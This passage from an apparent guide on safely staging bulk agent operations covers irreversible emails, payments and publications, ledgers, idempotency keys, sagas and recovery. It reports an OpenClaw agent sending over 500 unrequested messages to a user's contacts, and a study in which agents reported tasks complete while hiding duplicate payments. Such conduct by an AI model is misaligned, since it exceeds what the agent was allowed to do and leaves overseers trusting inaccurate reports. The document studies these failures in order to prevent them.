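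## Messages, payments and publications that cannot be taken back

A company can hide or quarantine data only while the data stays in its own systems. An email, a payment or a published file reaches other people, who can read it, spend it or copy it. If an agent is sending 4,000 payment reminders and the first 50 are wrong, stopping the run at that point spares the other 3,950 customers, but the first 50 have already been sent the wrong reminder.

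### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is *reversible* if a later action can restore the earlier state completely, as when an agent puts back an old telephone number before anyone has dialled the new one. It is *compensable* if a later action can offset it at some cost, and *irreversible* if nothing the company does afterwards can offset its main effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent can get a refund for the flight, has to pay a fee to cancel the hotel, and can't unsend the confirmation email.

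An action can be irreversible even when the software offers an "undo" button. Recalling an email generally works only within one organisation's mail system, and a colleague who has already read that she is being made redundant still knows. A refund returns a customer's money, but not the fee the bank charged when the original payment overdrew the account. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that an action taken to compensate for an earlier one also needs permission and can fail.

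Deleting a post does not remove the copies other people have made. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in a release of the program. It deleted the release, but the code spread across thousands of pages on GitHub, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

Anthropic's attempt to remove those copies in bulk also went wrong. GitHub applied the company's copyright notice to a network of about 8,100 repositories. These included legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). Anthropic called this an accident and reduced the request to one repository and 96 copies. A preview of the full list would probably have exposed the problem before GitHub removed anything.

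An action can become irreversible within moments. An email can be deleted while it is in the outbox, but it can't be taken back once the customer has read it. Checks before the action are therefore more valuable here than they were for the customer merge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reminder agent has misread the accounts, and that this error would make it demand money from 240 customers who have already paid. Without staging, an average of 24 customers would receive a mistaken reminder. A canary of 50 with a 90% chance of catching the error would lower that average to 2.7.

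About 0.3 of those 2.7 customers are in the canary itself, so they are affected before its results can be checked. Checking the messages before sending any can protect them. If that check catches 80% of such faults, the average falls to about 0.5 customers overall, including about 0.06 in the canary. This assumes that the canary catches the remaining faults just as well, though they are probably harder to spot.

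### Drafts, seed addresses and small waves of messages

The agent should write all 4,000 reminders and save them as drafts. A program can then compare every name, address and amount with the accounts, and look for blank fields and repeated recipients. A reviewer can read a random sample of the drafts. If the reviewer reads 299 and finds no errors, the company learns as much about errors in the text as it would from a clean canary of 299, and no customer has received anything. The company then has to send these saved drafts, not newly written ones.

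Drafts don't show what happens in transit, so the company can send copies to *seed addresses*, which are mailboxes it controls at several email providers. The copies show whether the reminder ends up in the spam folder and whether the payment link works. They should contain real customers' details, because a made-up customer with one invoice won't expose a template that breaks with twelve invoices. The program that redirects the copies must also remove any other recipients, such as a customer's accountant.

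Employees can report problems that sending to a mailbox alone wouldn't reveal, such as a polite reminder that sounds like a threat. But they are an imperfect substitute for customers because they know the company's abbreviations and don't have overdue invoices of their own.

The mail system can also hold each message for a while before sending it. Unlike a bake time, a hold produces no reactions from recipients, so it helps only if somebody checks the messages during it or new information arrives. For example, if a customer pays during a two-hour hold, a program can delete the payment reminder. The agent shouldn't be able to shorten the hold.

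After these steps, the company still needs to send real reminders to a few customers, perhaps 20 drawn from different groups, and then to 200. Failed deliveries show up within minutes, while replies such as "I paid this last week" may take days. Many bulk emails come from an address that nobody reads, and if the company used one, it would miss these replies, which are its best signal. If three of the first 20 customers reply that they have already paid, the company can keep the other 3,980 reminders in the outbox.

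### An agent that sent over 500 messages

This staging works only for messages somebody plans to send. In late January 2026, software engineer Chris Boyd began using the OpenClaw agent to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

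The article, which The Star reprinted in full as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), relies on Boyd's account and gives no technical cause. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the program was "simply not done yet" and was meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks.

The article doesn't suggest that Boyd had asked for a mass mailing, so there was no list from which to draw a canary. The digest had gone only to Boyd, so even a month of faultless digests would not have tested what the agent would do with his contacts. A limit outside the agent would have helped whatever the cause. If the messaging program had allowed only five messages an hour, and only to Boyd, nobody else would have received any.

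### Payments and the Bithumb error

Before any money moves, a program can compare the agent's list of payments with *control totals* that somebody has worked out separately. These include the number of payments, their sum, the largest single payment and the currency. In the earlier example of 4,000 credits of $20 each, the sum must be $80,000.

The South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb lacked such a check on 6 February 2026, when an employee paying out prizes from a promotion entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won. No AI was involved. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*, which summarises a Bank of Korea analysis, reports that Bithumb meant to pay out 620,000 won, or about $430, but credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth around 60 trillion won.

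Reuters reported that 695 customers received the mistaken payout, while Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* gives 249. The smaller number fits the plan better, since the planned total of 620,000 won would have covered at most 310 prizes at the minimum of 2,000 won each.

The payout would have passed a check that compared only the numbers, because Bithumb meant to pay 620,000 won and paid 620,000 bitcoin. In won, the payout was nearly 100 million times too large. It was also more bitcoin than Bithumb held and nearly 3% of all the bitcoin that can ever exist, so even a generous limit would have stopped it. But the employee didn't need a supervisor's approval, and Bithumb compared its customer ledger with its holdings only once a day.

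Bithumb had included a test account in the promotion, and staff discovered the error 20 minutes after it happened, when another employee looked at that account as part of their routine. If Bithumb had used the test account as a canary, paying it first and checking it before paying anyone else, the error would have cost almost nothing.

Instead, Bithumb took another 20 minutes to respond, and customers sold 1,788 of the bitcoins. The price on the exchange fell from about 98 million won to 81 million. Other customers lost around a billion won through panic selling, automatic sell orders, and forced sales of bitcoin they had pledged for loans, which the falling price triggered.

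Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins, but this figure overstates how reversible the error was, because most of them had existed only as entries in Bithumb's own ledger, which it could correct. Sales of the remaining 0.3% caused the losses, including for people who had never received a wrong payment. By June, Bithumb had paid about 2.5 billion won in compensation, according to Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*. It also sued four customers who refused to return what they had received. By early November, it had won three of these cases at first instance, and the largest, over about 500 million won, was still undecided, according to 홍 (2026), in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목*.

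South Korea's Financial Services Commission responded with new requirements for exchanges in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). A program must block any payout that doesn't match the planned unit and quantity, a third party must check each manual entry, and larger payouts need more approvals. Exchanges must also compare their ledgers with their holdings every five minutes and automatically halt transactions if the mismatch is large. This comparison can only limit the damage from a wrong payout that the earlier checks failed to prevent.

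A separate account with a limited balance is a simpler safeguard. Upbit, another Korean exchange, uses dedicated accounts for promotions and sets aside the payout amount in advance, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Bitcoin Now] How To Prevent a 'Second Bithumb Incident'*. An account that held only 620,000 won could not have paid out any bitcoin. For the $20 credits, the company could give the agent an account holding $80,000. The account would also need a limit on each payment, or the agent could send the whole balance to one customer.

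### Delays and test payments

Card payments have two steps that a company can use for staging. *Authorisation* reserves an amount on the customer's card, and *capture* collects it later. An agent that charges 4,000 customers can authorise one wave, let a program compare the amounts with the invoices, and capture only the correct ones. The company can cancel a wrong authorisation without refunding a payment. But the reservation may tie up the customer's money for days, so the agent should authorise in small waves too.

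Banks often process ordinary transfers in batches at set times, and a company can usually withdraw a batch before the bank's cut-off. An agent should submit each wave early enough for the checks to finish before the cut-off. Instant transfers cannot be withdrawn this way, so a slower method is safer for a large run.

A tiny test payment can show that an account exists and, if the recipient confirms the payment, that the account belongs to the right person. It doesn't show that the real amount is correct, and an error in the currency unit can make the test payment itself large. If the Bithumb employee had tried a payment of one won, the same mistake would have sent one bitcoin, then worth about 98 million won. The first test payment should therefore go to an account the company owns. If a payment request times out, the agent has to find out whether the payment went through before it tries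 again.

### Publications and the speed of copying

A reviewer can preview a publication exactly, by opening the same file that readers will receive. npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, now supports this kind of review. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that an automated program can upload a finished package to a queue, where users can't install it until a human maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The maintainer can also restrict the program to this queue, so that npm rejects its attempts to publish directly.

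A maintainer can download the queued package and compare its files with those in the previous version. Such a comparison would probably have revealed the 59.8 MB file that contained the source code in the accidental Claude Code release.

npm's *Staged publishing* describes some gaps in the queue. For a new package, npm immediately publishes a placeholder, so the package's name becomes public before anyone approves it. Maintainers can also approve up to 100 packages with a single confirmation. If some fail, npm doesn't withdraw the ones that succeeded.

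Once a maintainer approves a package, everyone can install it, so the queue can block a release but can't limit it to a few users first. To limit the first audience, the maintainer can publish the package under a separate label, such as "next", which users have to request. This works well for broken code, because most users keep installing the old version, but not for secrets, because one reader is enough to copy a password. A program therefore has to search every file for secrets before anyone outside the company can see it.

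Opening a pull request in a public repository also publishes it immediately and usually notifies the maintainers. An agent with 300 pull requests to open can prepare them all in private copies of the repositories, open five, and wait for the maintainers' reactions before opening the rest.

### When the first wave affects everyone else

Customers talk to each other, so even a small first wave of messages can reveal the whole operation. Suppose a company tells 50 of its 4,000 customers about a price rise, and each has a 2% chance of posting the news publicly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With a wave of ten, it is about 18%. The company should have its website and support staff ready before it sends the first message. The news may also change how the remaining customers behave, which would make them a less reliable comparison group.

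Some messages have to reach everyone at once. Stock market rules, for example, generally prevent a listed company from giving important news to a few investors first. The company can still check every draft, send copies to seed addresses, and test its mail system by sending a harmless newsletter to the same recipients. This test can reveal outdated addresses and overloaded servers, but not a wrong figure in the announcement.

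A company can often announce a price rise well before it takes effect, which leaves time to stage the notices. If the new price applies to everyone from 1 March and the contract requires 30 days' notice, the company can send the letters in waves during the last two weeks of January. All customers still pay the new price from the same day, and an error in the first wave reaches only a few of them. A warning about a dangerous product is different, because staging it leaves some customers using the product for longer. The company should check the warning as well as it can in a few minutes, then send it to everyone.

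The first recipients also bear a risk on behalf of everyone else. Choosing them at random spreads that risk among customers over time, but the company can't promise to repair their damage first if it can't be repaired. It can reduce the harm by sending the first customers a friendly reminder instead of a final demand. Their replies will show whether the agent picked the right customers and amounts, but the final demand still needs its own test because it is a different message.

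### Holding irreversible steps until the others have settled

Mohammadi and colleagues built *Atomix*, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and controls when the agent's actions become final. A developer labels each kind of action in advance. In the holiday example, it works as follows:

1. The agent reserves the flight, hotel and car. Atomix lets these requests through because it can cancel them later.
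2. The agent asks to send the confirmation email. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. The program that directs the agent declares the task complete, after which Atomix accepts no further actions for it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings can still interfere.
5. If everything has succeeded, Atomix sends the email. If the flight has failed, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

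In one test, 500 emails should not have gone out because something failed or changed before the task was complete. Atomix sent none, a system that relied on compensating actions afterwards sent 400, and one that returned to a saved state and tried again sent 200. Two other designs also sent none, but they required more code for each tool. In a separate test, all the systems delivered 500 valid emails.

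These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers put email in the wrong category, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. Atomix also can't control actions that bypass it. If a task includes two irreversible steps, such as a payment and a letter about it, the payment may go through before the letter fails, and no program outside the two services can prevent this.

The payment reminders could follow the same order. For each wave, the agent would first update the customers' records and attach the invoices, both of which it can undo, and the mail system would send the reminders only after those steps had succeeded. Atomix doesn't check whether a message is right, but it lets a company add its own check before the final step, which could be the promotion rule. This order isn't always possible, since an agent that needs a supplier's price before it can buy something has to send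 the enquiry first.

### Human approval for actions outside the company

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of local data before an agent changes or deletes it. A saved copy can't undo a sent email or a published message, so Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. The system refuses a request if nobody answers it within a set time, 300 seconds by default. It also limits the number of requests, so an attacker can't wear people down until they approve without reading. Fokou tested the system on 280 simulated attacks, so the results don't show how well people would judge ordinary messages.

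As in the customer merge, a person can approve the reminders one saved wave at a time. If nobody answers an approval request, refusing it is sensible for reminders, because they can wait until morning. Refusing is riskier for a legal notice due at midnight, so the company should make sure somebody is available to approve it.

The company should also record which approval released each message or payment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's commitments to the outside world must stay traceable to the internal records that authorised them. Its survey of 435 works found that research had focused more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to govern it or recover from errors. If the reminder run stops after a faulty wave of 50, such a record lets the company send a correction to only those 50 customers. Without it, the company might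 have to write to all 4,000, including the 3,950 who never got the faulty message.

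## Stopping halfway and resuming safely

A record of what each request did also matters when a run stops before the end. Staging deliberately leaves some items changed and others unchanged after every wave, and a month-long bake time keeps them that way for a month. An unstaged run leaves the same mixed state if it crashes, but a company that stages its operations has to be able to work normally during it.

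While the agent is rewriting 50,000 telephone numbers in international format, the same number could appear as 020 7946 0118 in one record and +44 20 7946 0118 in another. Most programs that dial customers can handle both forms, but a search for duplicate customers will miss the match if it compares the numbers as text. The plus sign shows which form a record is in, but if the agent were converting invoice amounts from pounds to pence, an entry of 500 could mean £500 or £5, and nobody could tell which from the record.

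A mixed state is therefore safe only if each item is completely old or completely new, and every program that uses the items can recognise and handle both forms. Database engineers arrange this with a sequence that Hodgson (2023) calls expand/contract. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* also names the step in between. For the telephone numbers, it would work like this:

1. **Expand.** The company adds a second field for the international number. Programs that save a number now write it to both fields, which Hodgson calls a dual write. Programs that look up a number use the new field if it has been filled in, and the old one otherwise.
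2. **Migrate.** The agent fills in the new field, one wave at a time.
3. **Contract.** When every record and every program uses the new field, the company removes the old one.

The agent can safely stop anywhere in the second step. The company can also go back to the old field, because the dual writes keep it up to date. But the company has to maintain both fields and their code, and remember to do the third step.

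### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, forgot that last step for nine years. In August 2012 the omission cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power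 Peg on. An order with this flag would activate the new function on an updated server and Power Peg on any other.

Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, on a few servers each day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The programme hadn't started, so the days between stages probably revealed little about how the servers would handle the flag. On 1 August seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 customer orders.

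Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, which made it worse. This restored the old program, which was safe only when no order carried the flag. Incoming orders still carried it, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Giving the new function its own flag would have prevented the confusion. So would a checklist on which somebody confirmed the installation on each of the eight servers, and the SEC concludes that a simple double-check could have averted the events. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

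### A halt at item 18,204

Suppose the company has no second telephone field, and the agent's script overwrites the old numbers directly. The run has passed waves of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records and is 7,094 records into the final wave when the computer running the script loses its connection. The last record the script started was number 18,204.

The script had up to 20 requests open at a time, and they didn't finish in order. Of the 18,204 records it had started, 18,186 are *done*, because the database confirmed the change. Four are *not done*, because the database rejected the request. The other 14 are *unknown*, because the script sent a request and never received a reply. The 31,796 records the script never reached are also *not done*. Restarting at 18,205 would skip the four rejected records and any of the 14 that didn't change.

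Restarting from the first record is safe only if the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that it has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting the number to +44 20 7946 0118 is idempotent, but removing the first digit and putting +44 in front is not, so a second pass would ruin 18,186 correct numbers.

To tell the three groups apart, the company needs a *ledger*, a table with one row per item:

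| Item | Intended change | Prior value | Request key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,169 | +44 20 7946 0118 | 020 7946 0118 | phones-18169 | Done |
| 18,171 | +44 20 7946 0342 | 020 7946 0342 | phones-18171 | Sent, no reply |
| 18,190 | +44 20 7946 0705 | 020 7946 0705 | phones-18190 | Rejected |
| 18,205 | +44 20 7946 0561 | 020 7946 0561 | phones-18205 | Not sent |

The intended change is the exact new value, not a description such as "reformat", so nobody has to work it out again after a restart. The prior value makes the change reversible. The request key is a unique label the script attaches to the request.

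The script has to mark an item as sent in its ledger before it sends the request, and record the outcome afterwards. If it recorded only completed items, a crash between the change and the record would make a changed item look untouched. With this order, a crash just before sending still looks the same in the ledger as a crash just after, but the uncertainty is limited to items marked as sent that have no recorded outcome.

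An ordinary program should keep the ledger, in storage that survives a crash of the script and of the agent.

### How to resume

The company can then restart the run as follows:

1. The operator cancels the old run's permission and makes sure its script has ended. Otherwise two copies of the script might work through the same list.
2. The operator finds out why the run stopped. After a lost connection, the same script can continue. If the script was at fault, the corrected version needs a new canary.
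3. A program confirms that the list and the script still match the fingerprints saved with the canary.
4. For each unknown item, the program reads the record. If it contains the new number, the program marks the item as done. If it contains the old number, the program sends the request again with the same key. If it contains anything else, a person decides.
5. The program retries rejected items only after somebody has dealt with the reason for the rejection.
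6. Before changing an item that the script never reached, the program checks that the record still holds the prior value in the ledger. It sets aside any record that somebody has edited.
7. The run begins again with a small slice, perhaps 100 records, and a check. The script is the same, but the service or the agent's permissions may have changed during the halt.
8. At the end, the program reads the records back and confirms that the outcomes in the ledger add up to 50,000.

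If an agent has to judge the remaining items itself, its new session also needs the full original instructions, because a summary of the old session may omit some of them.

In the example, the program might find that nine of the 14 unknown records have the new number, four have the old one, and one has a different number that a colleague entered. It would then mark the nine as done, repeat the four requests and refer the last record to a person.

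A request that got no reply may still arrive later. If a customer has reported a new number in the meantime and staff have entered it, the delayed request could overwrite it. Some services accept conditional requests, which change a field only if it still holds a stated value. If the request states the old number, it will have no effect once staff have entered the new one.

### How often agents repeat an action

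Repeating a request is riskier when the operation isn't idempotent. If an agent is giving customers a $20 credit and one request times out, repeating it may credit the customer twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents deal with this uncertainty. Nine recent models worked with six simulated services, which published posts, charged customers, managed support tickets, sent e-mails, stored data and installed software. A typical task was to bill two or three customers for an invoice and notify the finance department. The test software introduced twelve kinds of fault, such as a lost reply, a batch that stopped halfway or a request the network delivered twice. It also kept its own list of everything that took effect, so the count of duplicates didn't depend on the agents' reports. The study covered 25,930 attempts at such tasks, some of them with three commercial agent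 programs.

The main experiment produced these rates of duplicates:

| Fault | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The change took effect but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The leading models handle a lost reply well because they check whether the change was made before they try again. This check fails when the original request is still in transit, because the agent finds no change and sends a second request, and then both take effect. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the delay that the service documented for its search results, which was unrelated to when the original request would arrive. When the network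 delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check.

An unreliable check can be worse than none. The leading models created duplicates in 28–31% of cases when they could look up past actions in a service, but in 13% when they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

Part of the leading models' caution came from an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models. A company should therefore include this instruction, though it doesn't help if the network repeats the request.

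Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they had created. They reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. In a bulk operation, the company therefore has to check the service's own records for duplicates. The total credits paid should equal the number of customers times $20.

These percentages apply only to requests that have already gone wrong. Li caused the faults deliberately, so the study can't show how often they occur in practice. But even rare faults add up over thousands of requests. If an agent sends 50,000 credits and 50 requests time out while still in flight, a duplicate rate of 56% means that about 28 customers get the money twice.

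### Why checking alone cannot prevent duplicates

A better model would not solve the problem of the request in flight. Li proves that when a request times out, an agent can't tell whether the network has lost it or only delayed it. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check returns the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent will behave the same way in both cases.

In the first situation, the agent can finish the task only by resending the request. Suppose it always does so within a time *T*, and that changes take a time *λ* to show up in a check. If the delay in the second situation is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent will see nothing unusual before it resends the request there too. The original then also arrives, and the customer gets two credits. This holds for any *T*, so even if the agent waits longer before resending, a longer delay can still cause a duplicate.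 An agent that never resends avoids duplicates but leaves the task unfinished whenever the request was lost.

If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than *Δ* after the agent sends it, one option is for the agent to wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then check. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes got the right result in 99% of attempts. But few services state such a limit. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that assumed a limit of one hour succeeded in only 84% of attempts, and the average task took 50 minutes.

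The alternative is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. The service carries out the first request it receives with a given key and returns the same result for any later one. The agent can then repeat the request until it gets a reply. If the original request arrives after a repeat, the service does not carry it out again.

When Li changed the simulated services so that every such action accepted a key, agents used a key in 98% of attempts without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Retries with the original key produced no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again, for instance by adding "-retry1".

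A program should therefore create the keys, one per item, and save them in the ledger before the run starts. It should also check how long the service stores them. Zhu and colleagues point out that an expired key no longer makes a retry safe. If a run stops on Friday and the keys expire after a day, repeating the requests whose outcomes are unknown on Monday could pay those customers twice.

The request itself also has to stay the same. Li modelled the billing service on Stripe, a payment company that rejects a previously used key if the payment details have changed. This protects against an agent that restarts and calculates a different amount.

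The company should also look for automatic retries in the software between the agent and the service. A common type repeats every failed request up to three times without informing the model. In Li's tests, these retries reduced the share of tasks with exactly the right result from 72% to 50%, because each lost reply led to a duplicate before the agent could check.

### Roll back, roll forward or leave the mix

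A halt also gives the company a chance to decide whether to continue. Suppose a reviewer reads more of the changed telephone numbers during the pause and finds the fault from the earlier example, in which extensions after a slash were lost. If the fault affects one record in a thousand, about 18 of the 18,186 changed records are damaged.

*Rolling forward* means repairing the fault and completing the run. A program searches the prior values in the ledger for a slash, finds the 18 records and restores their extensions. The corrected script then passes a new canary and processes the remaining records. This is usually less work when most changes are right and the company can identify the wrong ones.

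*Rolling back* means restoring the prior values of all 18,186 records, including the roughly 18,168 that were updated correctly. It makes sense if the company no longer wants the change, or if many records are wrong and nobody can tell which. But the reversal is also a bulk operation, so it needs its own canary, waves and ledger. It probably relies on a script that the company has tested less than the original. If the company had kept the old numbers in a separate field, its programs could have gone back to reading that field.

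The company can also leave the records in a mix of formats. If every program can handle both formats and the other 31,796 customers have been inactive for years, finishing the run may not be worth the effort. But every new program will have to handle both formats too, and the people who know why will eventually leave. Leftovers can also cause harm later, as at Knight, where the unused code was harmless until somebody reused its flag. The company should at least document the mixture and set a date for reviewing it.

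Other people's edits complicate all three choices. If staff edit 2% of customer records a week, then a week after the halt they will have edited about 360 of the changed records. Restoring complete copies of the old records would erase all those edits. The rollback should restore only the telephone field, and only after comparing three values:

| Current number | Likely explanation | What the rollback does |
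|---|---|---|
| The number the agent wrote | Nobody has changed it since | Restores the prior value |
| The prior value | Somebody has already reversed the change | Nothing |
| Any other number | Somebody has entered a newer one | Leaves it and lists the record for a person |

A match doesn't prove that restoring the old value is safe. An employee may have called the customer and confirmed that the new number is right, without editing the record. Other systems may also have copied the new number, and the rollback has to restore those copies too.

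### Sagas

Many items need several changes, often in different systems, rather than the single change assumed so far. Suppose an agent moves customers to a new billing plan. For each customer, it cancels the old subscription, creates the new one and refunds the unused days. If it stops after the first step, the customer has no subscription, which is neither the old form nor the new one.

Within a single database, engineers can combine such steps into a *transaction*, which the database carries out completely or not at all. But a long transaction may block other work until it finishes. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, called a *saga*, so that other work can run between the steps. The system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or compensating transactions correct for the completed ones.

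Each step *T*ᵢ in the sequence *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. In the billing example, if the refund fails permanently, the system cancels the new subscription and then reinstates the old one.

An employee who looks at the account after the saga's first step may see a customer without a subscription and create one by hand. If the saga then fails and reinstates the old subscription, the customer will have two. The billing system should therefore mark the account as "change in progress" until the saga ends.

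In a bulk operation, it usually makes sense to treat each item as its own saga. If one customer's refund fails, that is a reason to reverse that customer's plan change, but not the changes already made for the 18,000 customers before. As with the payment reminders, any e-mail to the customer comes last.

### Agent systems that undo their own work

A traditional saga follows a fixed sequence of steps, but an agent often chooses its next step as it goes. Three recent systems handle this in different ways.

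In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), language models first draw up a complete plan with a compensating action for every step. The system stores the data, the history of actions and the dependencies between them outside the models' contexts. Separate checking agents with small contexts compare each result with the plan's requirements. If a flight booking fails, for example, the system can look up which hotel and train bookings depended on it and cancel them.

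The tests in March 2025 used planning puzzles, including a family dinner for which one guest's flight lands three hours late. When Claude 3.7 revised the plan by itself, it broke the task's requirements by leaving the oven unattended, allowing half an hour for an hour's drive and serving dinner late. SagaLLM addresses such errors by keeping the requirements in external storage and checking every new plan against them. The tests are only indirect evidence about reversing actions in real systems, because a dinner plan on paper can be revised freely.

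*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes a system in which the agent does the planning and a separate program records each of its requests before passing it on. If a request fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses all the agent's actions, starting with the most recent. It then notifies the agent, which continues from there.

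In simulated customer service for a telecom company, agents with RAC completed 99% of tasks, compared with 2% for SagaLLM and 1% for an ordinary agent. The other two mostly declined to act, which the test often counted as a success because it left no damage. SagaLLM did badly when something happened that its plan didn't cover. In one test without a spending limit, it made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its developers might have got better results.

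The hardest test for RAC resembled a small bulk operation. The agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. In most of the tests, RAC relied on a language model to work out which action reverses which, and the model can get this wrong. A developer can instead specify the pairs in advance, for example that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight".

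RAC has two more limits that matter for bulk operations. If it can't find a way to reverse an action, it assumes that the action had no lasting effect, so it would treat a sent e-mail as harmless. It also always reverses everything, so if an agent made 50,000 changes in one session and a late one failed permanently, RAC would try to undo all the earlier ones. To avoid this, the company would have to start a separate session for each item or write its own rule about how far to go back.

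Zhu and colleagues focus on cases where nobody knows whether an action has worked. Their program keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far, such as "the invoice exists", "it doesn't exist" and "it is on its way". It blocks any step, including a compensation, that could do new damage in even one of them.

In one experiment, two small language models each tried to complete 29 interrupted tasks. When they saw only the evidence, they reached a confirmed and safe result in 9 of 58 attempts. When a planning program also recommended the next step, they did so in 30. The same safety check blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the recommendations and 123 with them.

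But the planning may not have been necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planning program completed 28 of 37 tasks, and so did a simple set of fixed rules that checked, waited and retried. The rules took 0.14 seconds of computing time in total, while the planner took 9.5 seconds. A resume procedure like the eight steps above may therefore be enough, and it is easier to inspect. However, both programs had a complete list of the ways each service could behave, which a real company lacks.

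Some tasks remained unresolved under every method. Zhu et al. recommend handing these to a person with a list of what is known to have happened, what remains uncertain, what is still to do and which steps are allowed. For the one telephone number that a colleague changed during the halt, the list could consist of the ledger row and the current value.

There is still little research on recovery. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 had a mechanism for rolling back, and none of these reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Some of the 27 restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer reverse effects on the outside world. The survey isn't exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so a poorly targeted search is unlikely to explain the low number.

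A company that relies on resuming interrupted runs should test that process itself. In a sandbox, it can have the agent process 500 records and cut the connection at random moments, including between a request and its reply. After the restart, every record should have changed exactly once. Twenty such interruptions take little time and also show whether the staff on duty can find the ledger.
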